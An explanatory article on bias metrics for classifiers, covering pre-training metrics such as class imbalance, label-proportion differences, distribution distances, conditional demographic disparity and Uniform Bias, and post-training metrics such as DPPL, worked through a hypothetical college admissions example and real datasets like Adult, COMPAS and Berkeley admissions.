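# Pre-training and post-training bias metrics for classifiers

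## Groups, labels and predictions

Bias metrics for classifiers are numbers that compare two groups of people, either in the data used to train a model or in the trained model's predictions about them. Lenders, hospitals, schools and employers increasingly use classifiers to help make decisions about people, and a model trained on imbalanced data may reproduce the imbalance or make it worse. *Pre-training Data Bias*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines bias as "an imbalance in the training data or the prediction behavior of the model" across groups. Pre-training metrics measure imbalance in the data before a model is trained, while post-training metrics measure imbalance in the trained model's predictions.

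### What a classifier does

A classifier is a model that sorts records into categories. A binary classifier has only two categories, such as spam and not spam. A record is one row of a table. In a table of college applicants, each row describes one person, and the columns hold features such as school grades and home state. Another column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome for that person and what the model should learn to reproduce. The category the model assigns to that person is its prediction.

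During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to the labels in a set of records. Inference comes afterwards, when someone runs the trained model on records to obtain predictions. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes the records used for inference as unlabelled, and in everyday use they are. A college, for example, would run the model on this year's applicants because nobody has decided about them yet. To measure bias, however, an analyst usually picks records whose labels are already known, runs the model on them without the label column, and compares each prediction with the label.

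Those records normally come from the same collection as the training data. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) describes how, before large language models, researchers usually collected and labelled a dataset, trained a model on one part and evaluated it on the other. Most classifiers to which bias metrics are applied are still built and tested this way.

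Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 instead of a category, and a threshold turns the score into a prediction. In Google's example the threshold is 0.8, so a score of 0.9 becomes a positive prediction and a score of 0.7 a negative one. A person chooses the threshold separately from training. Moving it can change the same model's predictions for the same people, and any metric that depends on those predictions may change too.

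"Positive" has two meanings that can conflict. In a medical test, the positive class is the condition the test is meant to detect, so a positive result may mean a tumour. In the bias literature, a positive outcome is one that favours the person, such as an approved loan or an offer of a place. The meanings conflict in fraud detection, where the classifier is meant to detect fraud but the favourable outcome for a customer is "not fraud". An analyst who codes the labels the wrong way round will get the direction of the bias backwards.

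Some outcomes have more than two possible values. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reduces such outcomes to two values. If there are several categories, the analyst treats a subset of them as the positive outcome. If the model predicts a quantity, such as income, the analyst picks one or more cut-off values and checks which side of each cut-off a person falls on.

### The college admissions example

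Google Cloud's *Introduction to model evaluation for fairness* uses a hypothetical set of college applicants, 200 from California and 100 from Florida. Admission experts have given each applicant one of three labels: accept with a scholarship, accept without one, or reject. Google Cloud makes the problem binary by treating both kinds of acceptance as the positive outcome and rejection as the negative one. If the college gave scholarships mostly to Californians, the binary labels would not show it.

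Every comparison needs two groups. Hardt and colleagues label the group that bias may disadvantage d and the remaining records a, for "advantaged". Here, California is group a and Florida is group d. In practice, the letters fix which group comes first in a subtraction. They also express a presumption about which group is disadvantaged, and the measurements may well show that it was wrong. The data does not determine which groups to compare, and Hardt and colleagues note that the choice often takes knowledge of the field and the particular application.

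After training, each applicant has both a label and a prediction, which allows four combinations:

- A true positive (TP) is an applicant with an "accept" label whom the model also accepts.
- A false negative (FN) has an "accept" label, but the model rejects the applicant.
- A false positive (FP) has a "reject" label, but the model accepts the applicant.
- A true negative (TN) has a "reject" label, and the model rejects the applicant as well.

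A confusion matrix is the table of these four counts. For the college there are two of them, one for each state:

| Group | Label | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (a) | Accept | 50 (TP) | 10 (FN) | 60 |
| California (a) | Reject | 20 (FP) | 120 (TN) | 140 |
| California (a) | Both | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Florida (d) | Accept | 20 (TP) | 0 (FN) | 20 |
| Florida (d) | Reject | 30 (FP) | 50 (TN) | 80 |
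| Florida (d) | Both | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Analysts keep a separate confusion matrix for each group because combining them hides how the errors are distributed. Adding the two matrices together gives 70 true positives, 10 false negatives, 50 false positives and 170 true negatives. These totals are useful for judging the model as a whole, but they don't show that all 10 false negatives are Californians, or that 30 of the 50 false positives come from Florida, which has half as many applicants. According to AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, most post-training metrics combine numbers from the confusion matrices of the different groups.

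"True" and "false" in these names mean that the prediction matches or doesn't match the label, which may itself be wrong. Google Cloud treats the experts' decisions as the truth but warns that they could be biased, since people made them. If the experts had been unfairly harsh on Floridians, some of the 30 Florida false positives would be good applicants whom the model was right to accept, but the confusion matrix would look the same.

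The example also uses the same 300 people as training data and test data, which simplifies the arithmetic because every metric uses the same labels. If the two sets were separate, the share of accepted Floridians could differ a little between them, and an analyst would have to allow for that when comparing a metric from one set with a metric from the other.

### Base rate and selection rate

Two proportions do most of the work in what follows. The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose label is positive. The selection rate is the share for whom the model predicts the positive outcome. With n for the number of people in the group:

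base rate = (TP + FN) / n

selection rate = (TP + FP) / n

Hardt and colleagues write q for the base rate and q̂ ("q-hat") for the selection rate, with the letter of the group as a subscript. For the college the values are:

| Group | Base rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| California (a) | 60/200 = 30% | 70/200 = 35% |
| Florida (d) | 20/100 = 20% | 50/100 = 50% |

California has the higher base rate and Florida the higher selection rate.

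True positives count towards both proportions, so any gap between a group's base rate and its selection rate comes from the errors. Each false positive adds an acceptance that is not in the labels, and each false negative leaves out one that the labels contain. For California, the model makes 20 false positives and 10 false negatives, so acceptances rise from 60 in the labels to 70 in the predictions. For Florida, it makes 30 false positives and no false negatives, so acceptances rise from 20 to 50. Equal numbers of false positives and false negatives cancel out, so an inaccurate model can still have a selection rate equal to the base rate.

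A pre-training metric depends only on group membership and labels. Google Cloud's *Data bias metrics for Agent Platform* therefore gives just four numbers for the college: 60 acceptances and 140 rejections for California, and 20 acceptances and 80 rejections for Florida. These are the totals by label in the confusion matrices. A post-training metric depends on the predictions, sometimes alone and sometimes compared with the labels, so it also requires the counts by prediction. For pre-training metrics, AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify* calls for a dataset and a configuration file. For post-training metrics, the configuration should also name a model or an endpoint, which is a running server that returns a model's predictions on request.

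### Where the names come from

The terms "pre-training" and "post-training" bias metrics come from SageMaker Clarify, a tool for detecting bias and explaining predictions in SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for machine learning. Amazon unveiled Clarify on 8 December 2020 (AWS, 2020; TechTarget, *Amazon SageMaker Clarify aims to mitigate bias in machine learning*). A 2021 paper by Hardt and colleagues, all but one of whom worked on Clarify at AWS, defines pre-training bias metrics as those that require only the dataset and post-training bias metrics as those that take the model's predictions into account.

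Google Cloud draws the same line under the names "data bias metrics" and "model bias metrics". These are arguably the better names, since they describe what is under examination instead of when the examination happens. The two companies' vocabularies differ elsewhere too:

| Term | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Group a, group d | Facet a, facet d | Slice 1, slice 2 |
| Label | Observed label | True label, or ground truth |
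| Base rate | Proportion of positive outcomes | Positive proportion in true labels |
| Selection rate | Proportion of predicted positive outcomes | Positive proportion in predicted labels |
| Pre-training metric | Pre-training bias metric | Data bias metric |
| Post-training metric | Post-training bias metric | Model bias metric |

AWS closed its Clarify tool to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features. The metrics can be computed without Clarify. AWS's *Clarify availability change* calls them "standardized arithmetic" and tells users to reproduce them with the free Python libraries pandas and scikit-learn. It still separates the pre-training metrics, which use label counts and class proportions, from the post-training metrics, which use a confusion matrix for each group.

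### The other meaning of "pre-training"

The two terms have a different meaning for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where both are stages of training. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a general "base model", which developers refine in post-training with further examples and feedback on its outputs. Hassid and colleagues trace the modern pre-training phase to ELMo, BERT and GPT-1, language models that researchers first trained on large amounts of general text and then adapted to particular tasks with labelled data.

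A pre-training bias metric is measured before any training on the dataset, and a post-training bias metric is measured after training is over. Google Cloud uses "post-training data" to mean a trained model's predictions, which are used to calculate model bias metrics, but to a developer of language models the phrase would suggest the examples used in the second stage of training.

Both meanings of "pre-training" can apply to a single project. Suppose a team uses a few thousand labelled applications to adapt a pre-trained language model to sort applicants into "accept" and "reject". The team can compute pre-training metrics on those applications before adapting the model. These metrics would describe only the applications, so they would not reflect any imbalance the model had learned from the general text it was pre-trained on.

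## Measuring a dataset before training

Pre-training metrics are simple arithmetic on counts, and most of the judgement is in deciding what to count. The analyst first chooses the positive label, which for the college is "accept", and then the group attribute, the column that records each person's group, which here is home state. An attribute such as age must first be divided into bands. AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics*, for instance, compares middle-aged people with people of all other ages.

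The result also depends on the comparison group. Hardt and colleagues compare group d with everyone else in the dataset, while Google Cloud compares two named groups. The two methods give the same result when the dataset has only two states. But suppose 100 Texans had also applied and the experts had accepted 10 of them. Florida's base rate would be 10 percentage points below California's, but only about 3 points below the combined rate for California and Texas (70 acceptances among 300 people). Both figures are correct, so a report should state which comparison it uses.

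Data cleaning can also change the counts slightly. The Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census, labels people by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. In *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation*, Scarone, Viola and colleagues count 1,179 high earners among 10,771 women, or 10.9%. AWS's *Learn how Amazon SageMaker Clarify helps detect bias* gives 11.4%, probably because AWS dropped incomplete records.

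After these choices, the college needs only four counts: the acceptances and rejections in each state.

### Class imbalance

Class imbalance (CI) compares the sizes of the two groups and ignores the labels:

CI = (n_a − n_d) / (n_a + n_d)

For the college, CI is (200 − 100) / 300 = 0.33. CI runs from −1, when everyone is in group d, to 1, when everyone is in group a. Group d's share of the data is (1 − CI) / 2, so group d makes up one third of the data when CI is 0.33 and one quarter when CI is 0.5. In the Adult data, with men as group a, AWS calculates a CI of 0.676 − 0.324 = 0.352.

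The "classes" in this metric's name, "class imbalance", are groups of people. In most of machine learning, the term means that one label is much rarer than another, as in a fraud dataset where 1% of transactions are fraudulent. Google Cloud calls the same metric the "difference in population size", which is harder to misread.

According to AWS's *Class Imbalance (CI)*, training favours the larger group because most of the errors to be reduced are there, and a model may also overfit the few examples of the smaller group. AWS suggests considering rebalancing the data before training if the imbalance is large. However, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, found that underrepresentation does less harm than researchers usually assume.

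### Difference in proportions of labels

The difference in proportions of labels (DPL) is the base rate of group a minus that of group d:

DPL = q_a − q_d

For the college, the difference in base rates is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The difference is positive when group a has the higher base rate and negative when group d does. For the Adult data, AWS gets 0.314 − 0.114 = 0.20.

A DPL of 0.10 can mean base rates of 55% and 45%, or of 11% and 1%, where one group gets the positive label eleven times as often as the other. DPL also doesn't show how much of the gap could be due to chance. If the 300 college applicants are a random sample from a larger pool, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 0.20. Analysts should therefore report the group sizes alongside DPL.

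### Distances between label distributions

AWS lists five more pre-training metrics that compare the two groups' label distributions, meaning the share of each group with each label. The distribution is 70% reject and 30% accept for California, and 80% reject and 20% accept for Florida. In the table, P_a and P_d stand for these distributions.

| Distance | Calculation | College | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
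| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | Sum over labels of P_a × ln(P_a / P_d) | 0.028 | 0 to infinity |
| Jensen-Shannon (JS) | Average of the KL from each group to the midpoint of the two distributions | 0.0067 | 0 to ln 2 (0.69) |
| Total variation (TVD) | Half the sum of the absolute differences | 0.10 | 0 to 1 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) | Largest absolute difference for any one label | 0.10 | 0 to 1 |
| Lp norm, with p = 2 | Square root of the sum of the squared differences | 0.14 | 0 to √2 (1.41) |

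The KL divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) = 0.122 − 0.093 = 0.028. AWS's *Kullback-Leibler Divergence (KL)* notes that KL divergence is not a true distance because it is asymmetric. Swapping California and Florida in the formula gives 0.026.

KL becomes infinite if a label occurs in group a but not in group d. AWS illustrates this with a dataset containing no men with a negative label, but its own calculation uses men as group a, which would make the result finite. For KL to be infinite, the women would have to lack the label. JS avoids the problem by comparing each group's label distribution with the average of the two. If Florida had no acceptances, KL would be infinite and JS would be about 0.12.

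The examples in AWS's *Total Variation Distance (TVD)* and *Lp-norm (LP)* subtract counts of people, but the stated ranges only make sense for proportions. Code that followed the TVD example would give the college a TVD of 50 (half of 60 + 40) on a scale that stops at 1. It would also give a large TVD for any two groups of different sizes, even if their base rates were identical.

With two labels, three of the five distances depend only on the size of DPL. If California's share of acceptances is 10 points higher than Florida's, its share of rejections must be 10 points lower, so both absolute differences equal the size of DPL. TVD is half the sum of the two differences and KS is the larger of them, so both also equal the size of DPL. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is √2 times the size of DPL. In Hardt and colleagues' results for a dataset of credit applications,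 DPL is −0.055, TVD and KS are both 0.055, and the Lp norm is 0.078. The three distances omit DPL's sign, so they don't show which group has the higher base rate.

KL and JS are zero exactly when DPL is zero, but otherwise their size also depends on how high the base rates are. DPL is 0.10 both for base rates of 55% and 45% and for base rates of 11% and 1%, but KL is 0.020 in the first case and 0.169 in the second. AWS advises using DPL alone for binary labels. That seems right as long as the analyst also reports the two base rates, which determine six of the eight pre-training metrics in AWS's table. Of the other two, CI compares group sizes, and conditional demographic disparity needs an extra column of data.

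The distances become more useful when there are more than two labels. Suppose 40 of the 60 accepted Californians had scholarships and none of the 20 accepted Floridians did. Then 20% of the Californian applicants were accepted with a scholarship, 10% were accepted without one and 70% were rejected. For Florida, the figures are 0%, 20% and 80%. DPL is still 0.10, because it merges the two kinds of acceptance, but TVD and KS are 0.20 and KL is infinite.

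With three labels, TVD and KS are still always equal. The differences add up to zero, so the largest in absolute value balances the other two and is half the sum of the absolute differences. The three-label example in AWS's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS)* gives a KS of 0.5, and TVD would also be 0.5. The two metrics can differ only when there are four or more labels. For example, differences of +0.10, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.10 give a TVD of 0.15 and a KS of 0.10. The L2 norm is no longer a fixed multiple of the other two metrics once there are three labels.

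### Conditional demographic disparity

A gap between two groups may disappear or reverse when the analyst splits the data by a third attribute. This is Simpson's paradox, which conditional demographic disparity is meant to detect.

The calculation starts with demographic disparity (DD), which is group d's share of all rejections minus its share of all acceptances:

DD = n_d(0) / n(0) − n_d(1) / n(1)

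Here (0) marks rejections, (1) marks acceptances, and n without a subscript counts both groups. Floridians received 80 of the college's 220 rejections and 20 of its 80 acceptances, so DD is 0.364 − 0.250 = 0.114. DD always has the same sign as DPL. Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is the average of group d's DD across subgroups of the records, weighted by the number of people in each subgroup.

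The classic case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)* reports that, overall, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of accepted ones, a demographic disparity (DD) of 0.14. The statistical language R has a built-in dataset of counts for the six largest departments, which gives the same percentages.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | DD for women |
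|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | −0.091 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | −0.009 |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | +0.029 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | −0.020 |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | +0.045 |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | −0.047 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) | +0.144 |

Department A rejected 332 people, 19 of them women (5.7%), and admitted 601, 89 of them women (14.8%). Its demographic disparity (DD) is 0.057 − 0.148 = −0.091. Averaging the six departments' DDs, weighted by number of applicants, gives a conditional demographic disparity (CDD) of −0.019. Accounting for department therefore changes the overall disparity against women into a very small one in their favour.

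The reason is that men and women tended to apply to different departments. Departments A and B admitted almost two thirds of their applicants, and just over half of the men applied to one of them, compared with 7% of the women. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

Hardt and colleagues write that women had the higher admission rate in each department. In these six departments, women had the higher rate in four, and men had it in C and E. The CDD can't show this because positive and negative disparities cancel in the average. Nearly all of the −0.019 comes from department A. The separate values are worth checking before relying on the average.

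The result also depends on the attribute used to split the data. If something had steered women away from departments A and B, splitting by department would remove that effect from the result. AWS connects the metric with "objective justification" in EU and UK discrimination law, and a court would have to consider whether the choice of department justifies the gap. DD is undefined in a subgroup where everyone has the same label, because one of its two divisions is then by zero.

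Two published formulas can mislead people who write their own code. The subgroup formula on AWS's page leaves out group d and subtracts the subgroup's share of all acceptances from its share of all rejections. For department A, this gives −0.22, which measures how readily the department accepted applicants overall. Hardt and colleagues instead describe the calculation used above. AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness library, has a function called conditional demographic disparity that averages over the groups being compared. Applied to home state in the college data, it gives −0.038 without using a third attribute.

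### Uniform Bias

The metrics so far compare one group with another. Uniform Bias (UB), which Scarone and colleagues presented at a conference on AI ethics in 2025, compares a group with the whole dataset:

UB = 1 − (base rate of the group / base rate of everyone)

The college accepted 80 of 300 applicants, or 26.7%. For Florida, UB is 1 − 0.20/0.267 = 0.25, and for California it is −0.125. UB is the fraction by which a group's positive outcomes fall short of the number it would have at the overall rate. Florida would have about 26.7 acceptances at that rate but has 20, which is 25% fewer. In the Adult data, women would need 2,594 high earners to match the overall rate but have 1,179, so UB is 0.55.

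Scarone and colleagues argue that UB is better than the impact ratio, which is the base rate of group d divided by that of group a. (The disparate impact ratio is the same calculation on predictions.) Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Their charge is that the ratio gives one value to datasets with very different amounts of bias. To show it, they construct datasets of 1,000 people in which 20% of group d and 80% of group a always have the positive label. The impact ratio is 0.25 every time, while UB runs from 0.015 to 0.749. Three of their cases are enough to see what is going on (the shortfall column is simple subtraction):

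| Size of group d | Positives in group d | Positives at the overall rate | Shortfall | UB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 995 | 199 | 202.0 | 3.0 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 100 | 250.0 | 150.0 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.749 |

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the impact ratio is at fault. Only the group sizes change from row to row. In every row, a member of group d has a 20% chance of the positive label and a member of group a has an 80% chance. UB compares group d's rate with the overall rate, and it is close to zero in the first row because group d is almost the entire dataset, which makes the two rates nearly the same. Women in the first kind of dataset get loans at a quarter of the men's rate, yet AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, describes them as getting nearly the expected number.

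The two measures answer different questions. The impact ratio compares people's chances. UB gives the share of a group's positives that are missing, if "complete" means the same total number of positives spread evenly over everyone. An analyst who knows the impact ratio (IR) and group d's share of the data (p) can work out UB without going back to the records:

UB = (1 − p)(1 − IR) / (p × IR + 1 − p)

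For Florida, with p = 1/3 and IR = 2/3, this gives 0.25 again. So for two groups and two labels, UB adds no information beyond CI and the impact ratio.

Scarone and colleagues also present a case with base rates of 8.2% and 10.2%, where the impact ratio of 0.804 just passes the four-fifths rule but UB is 0.18, above their limit of 0.10. The results differ mainly because the two thresholds are not equally strict. When group d is a small part of the data, UB is close to one minus the impact ratio, so the four-fifths rule is equivalent to a UB limit of about 0.20, twice the limit they use.

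UB is more helpful when there are many groups or labels, because it uses the same reference point for every group, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a comparison group. Scarone and colleagues apply it to COMPAS, a dataset of US offenders with low, medium or high reoffending risk scores. Non-white people receive a high score more often than people in the dataset as a whole, with a UB of −0.181. The sign is negative because they have more of this label than expected, and the label is unfavourable. Splitting that group by sex gives −0.290 for non-white men and +0.249 for non-white women, so the figure for race alone averaged two large deviations in opposite directions. DPL could also find this, but only if the analyst thought to define those groups.

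### Proxies for group membership

None of these calculations uses the features, even though features can reveal a person's group. If the college deletes the home-state column but keeps the name of each applicant's school, a model can still distinguish Californians from Floridians. Ceccon and colleagues call such features proxies and give the example of first names on a CV, which often reveal gender. A combination of features can be a proxy even if no single one is.

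Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by training a second classifier to predict each person's group from the other features, then calculating its AUC ("area under the curve"). In the example of Floridians and Californians, the AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one Floridian and one Californian in which the classifier assigns the Floridian the higher probability of being from Florida. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that the features completely reveal the group. To strengthen the proxies in their experiments, they add a column that contains the group plus random noise, with less noise making a stronger proxy. To weaken them, they remove the features most similar to the group attribute.

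The helper model's AUC is a pre-training metric because it describes only the dataset and is measured before the training of the classifier that the college wants to examine. Unlike a count, it requires someone to choose a type of helper, train it and run it, preferably on records it did not see in training, because a helper that has memorised its examples will look better than it is. A simple helper may also miss a combination of features that a more powerful one would find, so a low AUC is weaker evidence than a high one.

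A high AUC when predicting the group from the other features shows that deleting the group column will not remove group information from the model's inputs. It is not evidence of unfair labels, because the features could identify every Floridian in a dataset where both states had the same base rate.

### People missing from the data

A CI of 0.33 means the college's data has twice as many Californians as Floridians. Whether that is a problem depends on who will apply in future. If two thirds of future applicants will be Californian, the dataset is representative, and rebalancing it to bring CI to zero would make it less so. If half of them will be, Floridians are underrepresented. AWS recommends CI as a starting point for asking whether the groups in the data "reflect the real world", but CI is calculated only from the dataset, so the analyst also needs an outside figure, such as a census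 or last year's admissions records, to compare with each group's share.

*Fix Representation Before Fairness* is about data whose group shares differ from those of the population a model will serve. *Fix Representation Before Fairness* (2026) derives how much weight training should give each group in that case. Weighting a group up to its share of the target population removes one source of error, but it also makes the model lean heavily on a small number of records, and the accidents of those records then count for more. The best weight lies between the two shares:

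weight = (1 − γ) × share of the target population + γ × share of the training data

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. If Floridians are a third of the dataset and half of future applicants, and γ is 0.4, their weight should be 0.43. CI supplies one of the two shares in this formula and is silent on the other.

Base rates can also change when people are missing from the data. Suppose 50 more Floridians had considered applying but were put off by the fee, and the experts would have rejected all of them. With those 50 in the data, Florida's base rate would be 20/150, or 13%, and DPL would be 0.17 instead of 0.10. You can't detect this from the four counts. If a group is missing entirely, CI is 1 but DPL is undefined, because the group has no base rate.

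Very small groups raise a similar difficulty. If a dataset has three people from a group, one of whom was accepted, and the overall acceptance rate is also one third, UB is zero, but three people are too few to learn from. Scarone's *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* adds coverage constraints to the method for correcting a dataset. AIhub explains that these are meant to ensure every relevant subgroup has enough records.

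### What a difference in base rates can mean

Google Cloud writes that the college's positive DPL "may or may not indicate bias by itself". The same four counts, and therefore the same DPL of 0.10, could have arisen in different ways. Perhaps 20 of the 100 Floridians met the college's standard and the experts accepted all 20. Or perhaps 30 met it, the same proportion as in California, and the experts wrongly rejected 10 of them. Ceccon and colleagues imitate this kind of error in their experiments by flipping a chosen fraction of group d's positive labels to negative. In this example, the fraction would be one third.

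A third possibility is that the labels are accurate and the unfairness came earlier, for example because Florida's schools had received less money and fewer of their pupils could reach the standard. *A Principled Approach for a New Bias Measure* (Scarone, Viola and colleagues, 2024) uses the term historical bias for data that is perfectly sampled and measured but still reflects bias against a group. It distinguishes this from measurement bias, where the labels or features are a poor stand-in for what they are meant to record. Relabelling the applications would help with the second possibility but not the third.

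Ceccon and colleagues describe these problems in real datasets. Crime data reflects where police make arrests as well as where crimes happen, and medical data misses undiagnosed illnesses among people with poor access to care. Inaccurate labels can also hide a gap between groups. If 40% of the Floridians had met the standard and the experts had wrongly rejected a quarter of them, both states would have a base rate of 30% and DPL would be zero.

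Deciding between the explanations requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as a second panel of experts re-reading a sample of applications. It may also require a judgment about which differences are acceptable. In the COMPAS data, women receive high risk scores less often than people in the dataset overall, with a UB of 0.304. Scarone and colleagues accept that sociologists might consider this a real difference between men and women rather than discrimination, and their method lets an expert set a target other than equality. If the expert set the target rate for women at about 70% of the overall rate, the dataset would count as unbiased for women with high scores.

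## Why post-training metrics need the model's predictions

All the figures so far would be the same whichever model the college trained to decide on its applicants, because none of the calculations used that model. The difference in positive proportions in predicted labels (DPPL) does use it. It is the simplest post-training metric, the selection rate of group a minus that of group d:

DPPL = q̂_a − q̂_d

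Google Cloud's *Model bias metrics for Agent Platform* gives 70/200 − 50/100 = −0.15 for the college's model. DPL for the same 300 people is +0.10, so the two metrics have opposite signs.

No calculation on the dataset could have produced the −0.15. The argument has three premises:

1. DPPL depends on the model's predictions.
2. The same dataset is compatible with many models.
3. Those models do not all have the same DPPL.

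A calculation that uses only the dataset gives one answer per dataset, so if two models for that dataset have different DPPLs, the answer is wrong for at least one of them. The first premise follows from the formula, and the other two follow from the college's data.

### Three models for the same 300 applicants

Suppose the college considers three models. The first accepts everyone, the second reproduces every label, and the third is the model in Google Cloud's example.

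| Model | California selection rate | Florida selection rate | DPPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Copies the labels | 30% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Google Cloud's example | 35% | 50% | −0.15 |

An analyst who used DPL to estimate DPPL would be right only for the second model, and would get even the direction of the difference wrong for the third. More pre-training metrics would not help, since class imbalance, the distances and the strength of the proxies are also the same for all three models. Other post-training metrics vary between the models too. For example, California's accuracy minus Florida's is 0.10 for the first model, 0 for the second and 0.15 for the third.

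There are far more than three candidates. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, treat two models as the same if they make the same predictions, which allows 2^N different models for N records. For 300 applicants that is about 2 × 10^90, and their DPPLs cover every value from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.005. (If two applicants have identical features, a model without randomness must treat them alike, so duplicates reduce the number.)

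Nobody would use most of these models, and it is fair to ask whether the sensible ones agree. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that the group sizes and base rates limit which combinations of accuracy and selection-rate gap are possible. A perfectly accurate model must have a DPPL equal to DPL. Every error then loosens the limit. In the college data, one error on a Floridian moves DPPL by 0.01 and one error on a Californian moves it by 0.005, so the possible range is easy to work out:

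| Errors among 300 applicants | Accuracy | Lowest possible DPPL | Highest possible DPPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 96.7% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 80% | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Google Cloud's model makes 60 errors. Someone who had the whole dataset and knew the model was 80% accurate could only place its DPPL between −0.50 and 0.50. Laufer and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion, that the limit set by accuracy matters only for extremely accurate models.

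Dai and colleagues looked for the smallest gap among models with nearly equal accuracy on three real datasets. Removing the gap lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on a German credit dataset and a set of health records, and by slightly more than two points on the Adult census data. However, they searched over all possible sets of predictions, including many that no ordinary training method would produce.

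A model trained in the ordinary way can also have very different DPPL values on the same dataset, depending on the threshold that turns its scores into decisions. Suppose the college fits a logistic regression, which outputs a probability, with home state as the only feature. Without any penalty on its coefficients, the fitted model gives every Californian a score of 0.30 and every Floridian a score of 0.20, which are the two base rates. With a threshold of 0.15, the model accepts everyone, and DPPL is 0. With a threshold of 0.25, it accepts all the Californians and none of the Floridians, and DPPL is 1. With a threshold of 0.50, it rejects everyone, and DPPL is 0 again.

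Zhao and Gordon (2019) give a less artificial example in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. They trained five neural networks on the Adult data, where the base rates of men and women differ by 0.197. The networks had the same basic design, but four also had a penalty for internal features that revealed a person's sex, and its strength varied between them. The gap in selection rates was 0.189 without the penalty and 0.028 with the strongest one.

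### The identity linking DPPL to DPL

DPL is still part of DPPL, because a group's selection rate differs from its base rate only by the model's errors. Adding and subtracting FN shows how:

selection rate = (TP + FP) / n = (TP + FN) / n + (FP − FN) / n = base rate + (FP − FN) / n

Subtracting group d's version from group a's links the two metrics, provided both come from the same records:

DPPL = DPL + [(FP_a − FN_a) / n_a − (FP_d − FN_d) / n_d]

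For California the error term is (20 − 10) / 200 = 0.05, and for Florida it is (30 − 0) / 100 = 0.30. DPPL is therefore 0.10 + (0.05 − 0.30) = −0.15, as before. For the model that accepts everyone, the error terms are 0.70 and 0.80, and DPPL is 0.10 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.

DPL is the only term in this formula that comes from the dataset alone. The part in square brackets comes from the model's errors, and in the college example it is two and a half times the size of DPL, with the opposite sign. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias* attributes bias in predictions to two possible sources, the data and the algorithm. The formula doesn't quite separate them, because biased data can also cause errors. For instance, if a dataset contains very few Floridians, a model may make more mistakes about them, and the part in brackets would then include the effect of the imbalance.

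DPPL equals DPL whenever the two error terms are equal, which can happen even if the model is inaccurate. Suppose a model copies the labels for California, but in Florida it rejects 15 of the 20 applicants the experts accepted and accepts 15 whom they rejected. Florida's selection rate is still 20%, so DPPL is still 0.10, the same as DPL. A match between the two metrics is therefore weak evidence that a model has reproduced the labels.

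### When the groups have equal error rates

The error term is simpler if the model is equally good at judging both groups. This calls for two more rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive label whom the model accepts, TP / (TP + FN). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative label whom it accepts, FP / (FP + TN). With q for the base rate, a group's selection rate is:

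q̂ = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR = FPR + q × (TPR − FPR)

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the first FPR cancels when one group's selection rate is subtracted from the other's, which leaves:

DPPL = (TPR − FPR) × DPL

The multiplier is at most 1, and equals 1 only for a perfect classifier, so an imperfect classifier has a smaller gap in predictions than in labels. The two gaps have the same direction if the model does better than chance, meaning that TPR is higher than FPR.

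Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use a hypothetical bank that screens 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young workers for mortgages. The label is whether the person repaid on time, which one third of the experienced group and one tenth of the young group did, so DPL is 0.233. They compare three models:

| Model | TPR, experienced / young | FPR, experienced / young | Selection rate, experienced / young | DPPL |
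|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 0 |
| B | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43.3% / 34% | 0.093 |
| C | 70% / 70% | 10% / 25.6% | 30% / 30% | 0 |

Model B has equal error rates, and its DPPL is (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.233 = 0.093. Model A has equal error rates and equal selection rates, but only because people who would repay are no more likely to pass than people who wouldn't, which makes the model useless. Model C is useful and has equal selection rates, but a young worker who will not repay is about two and a half times as likely to pass as an experienced worker who will not repay.

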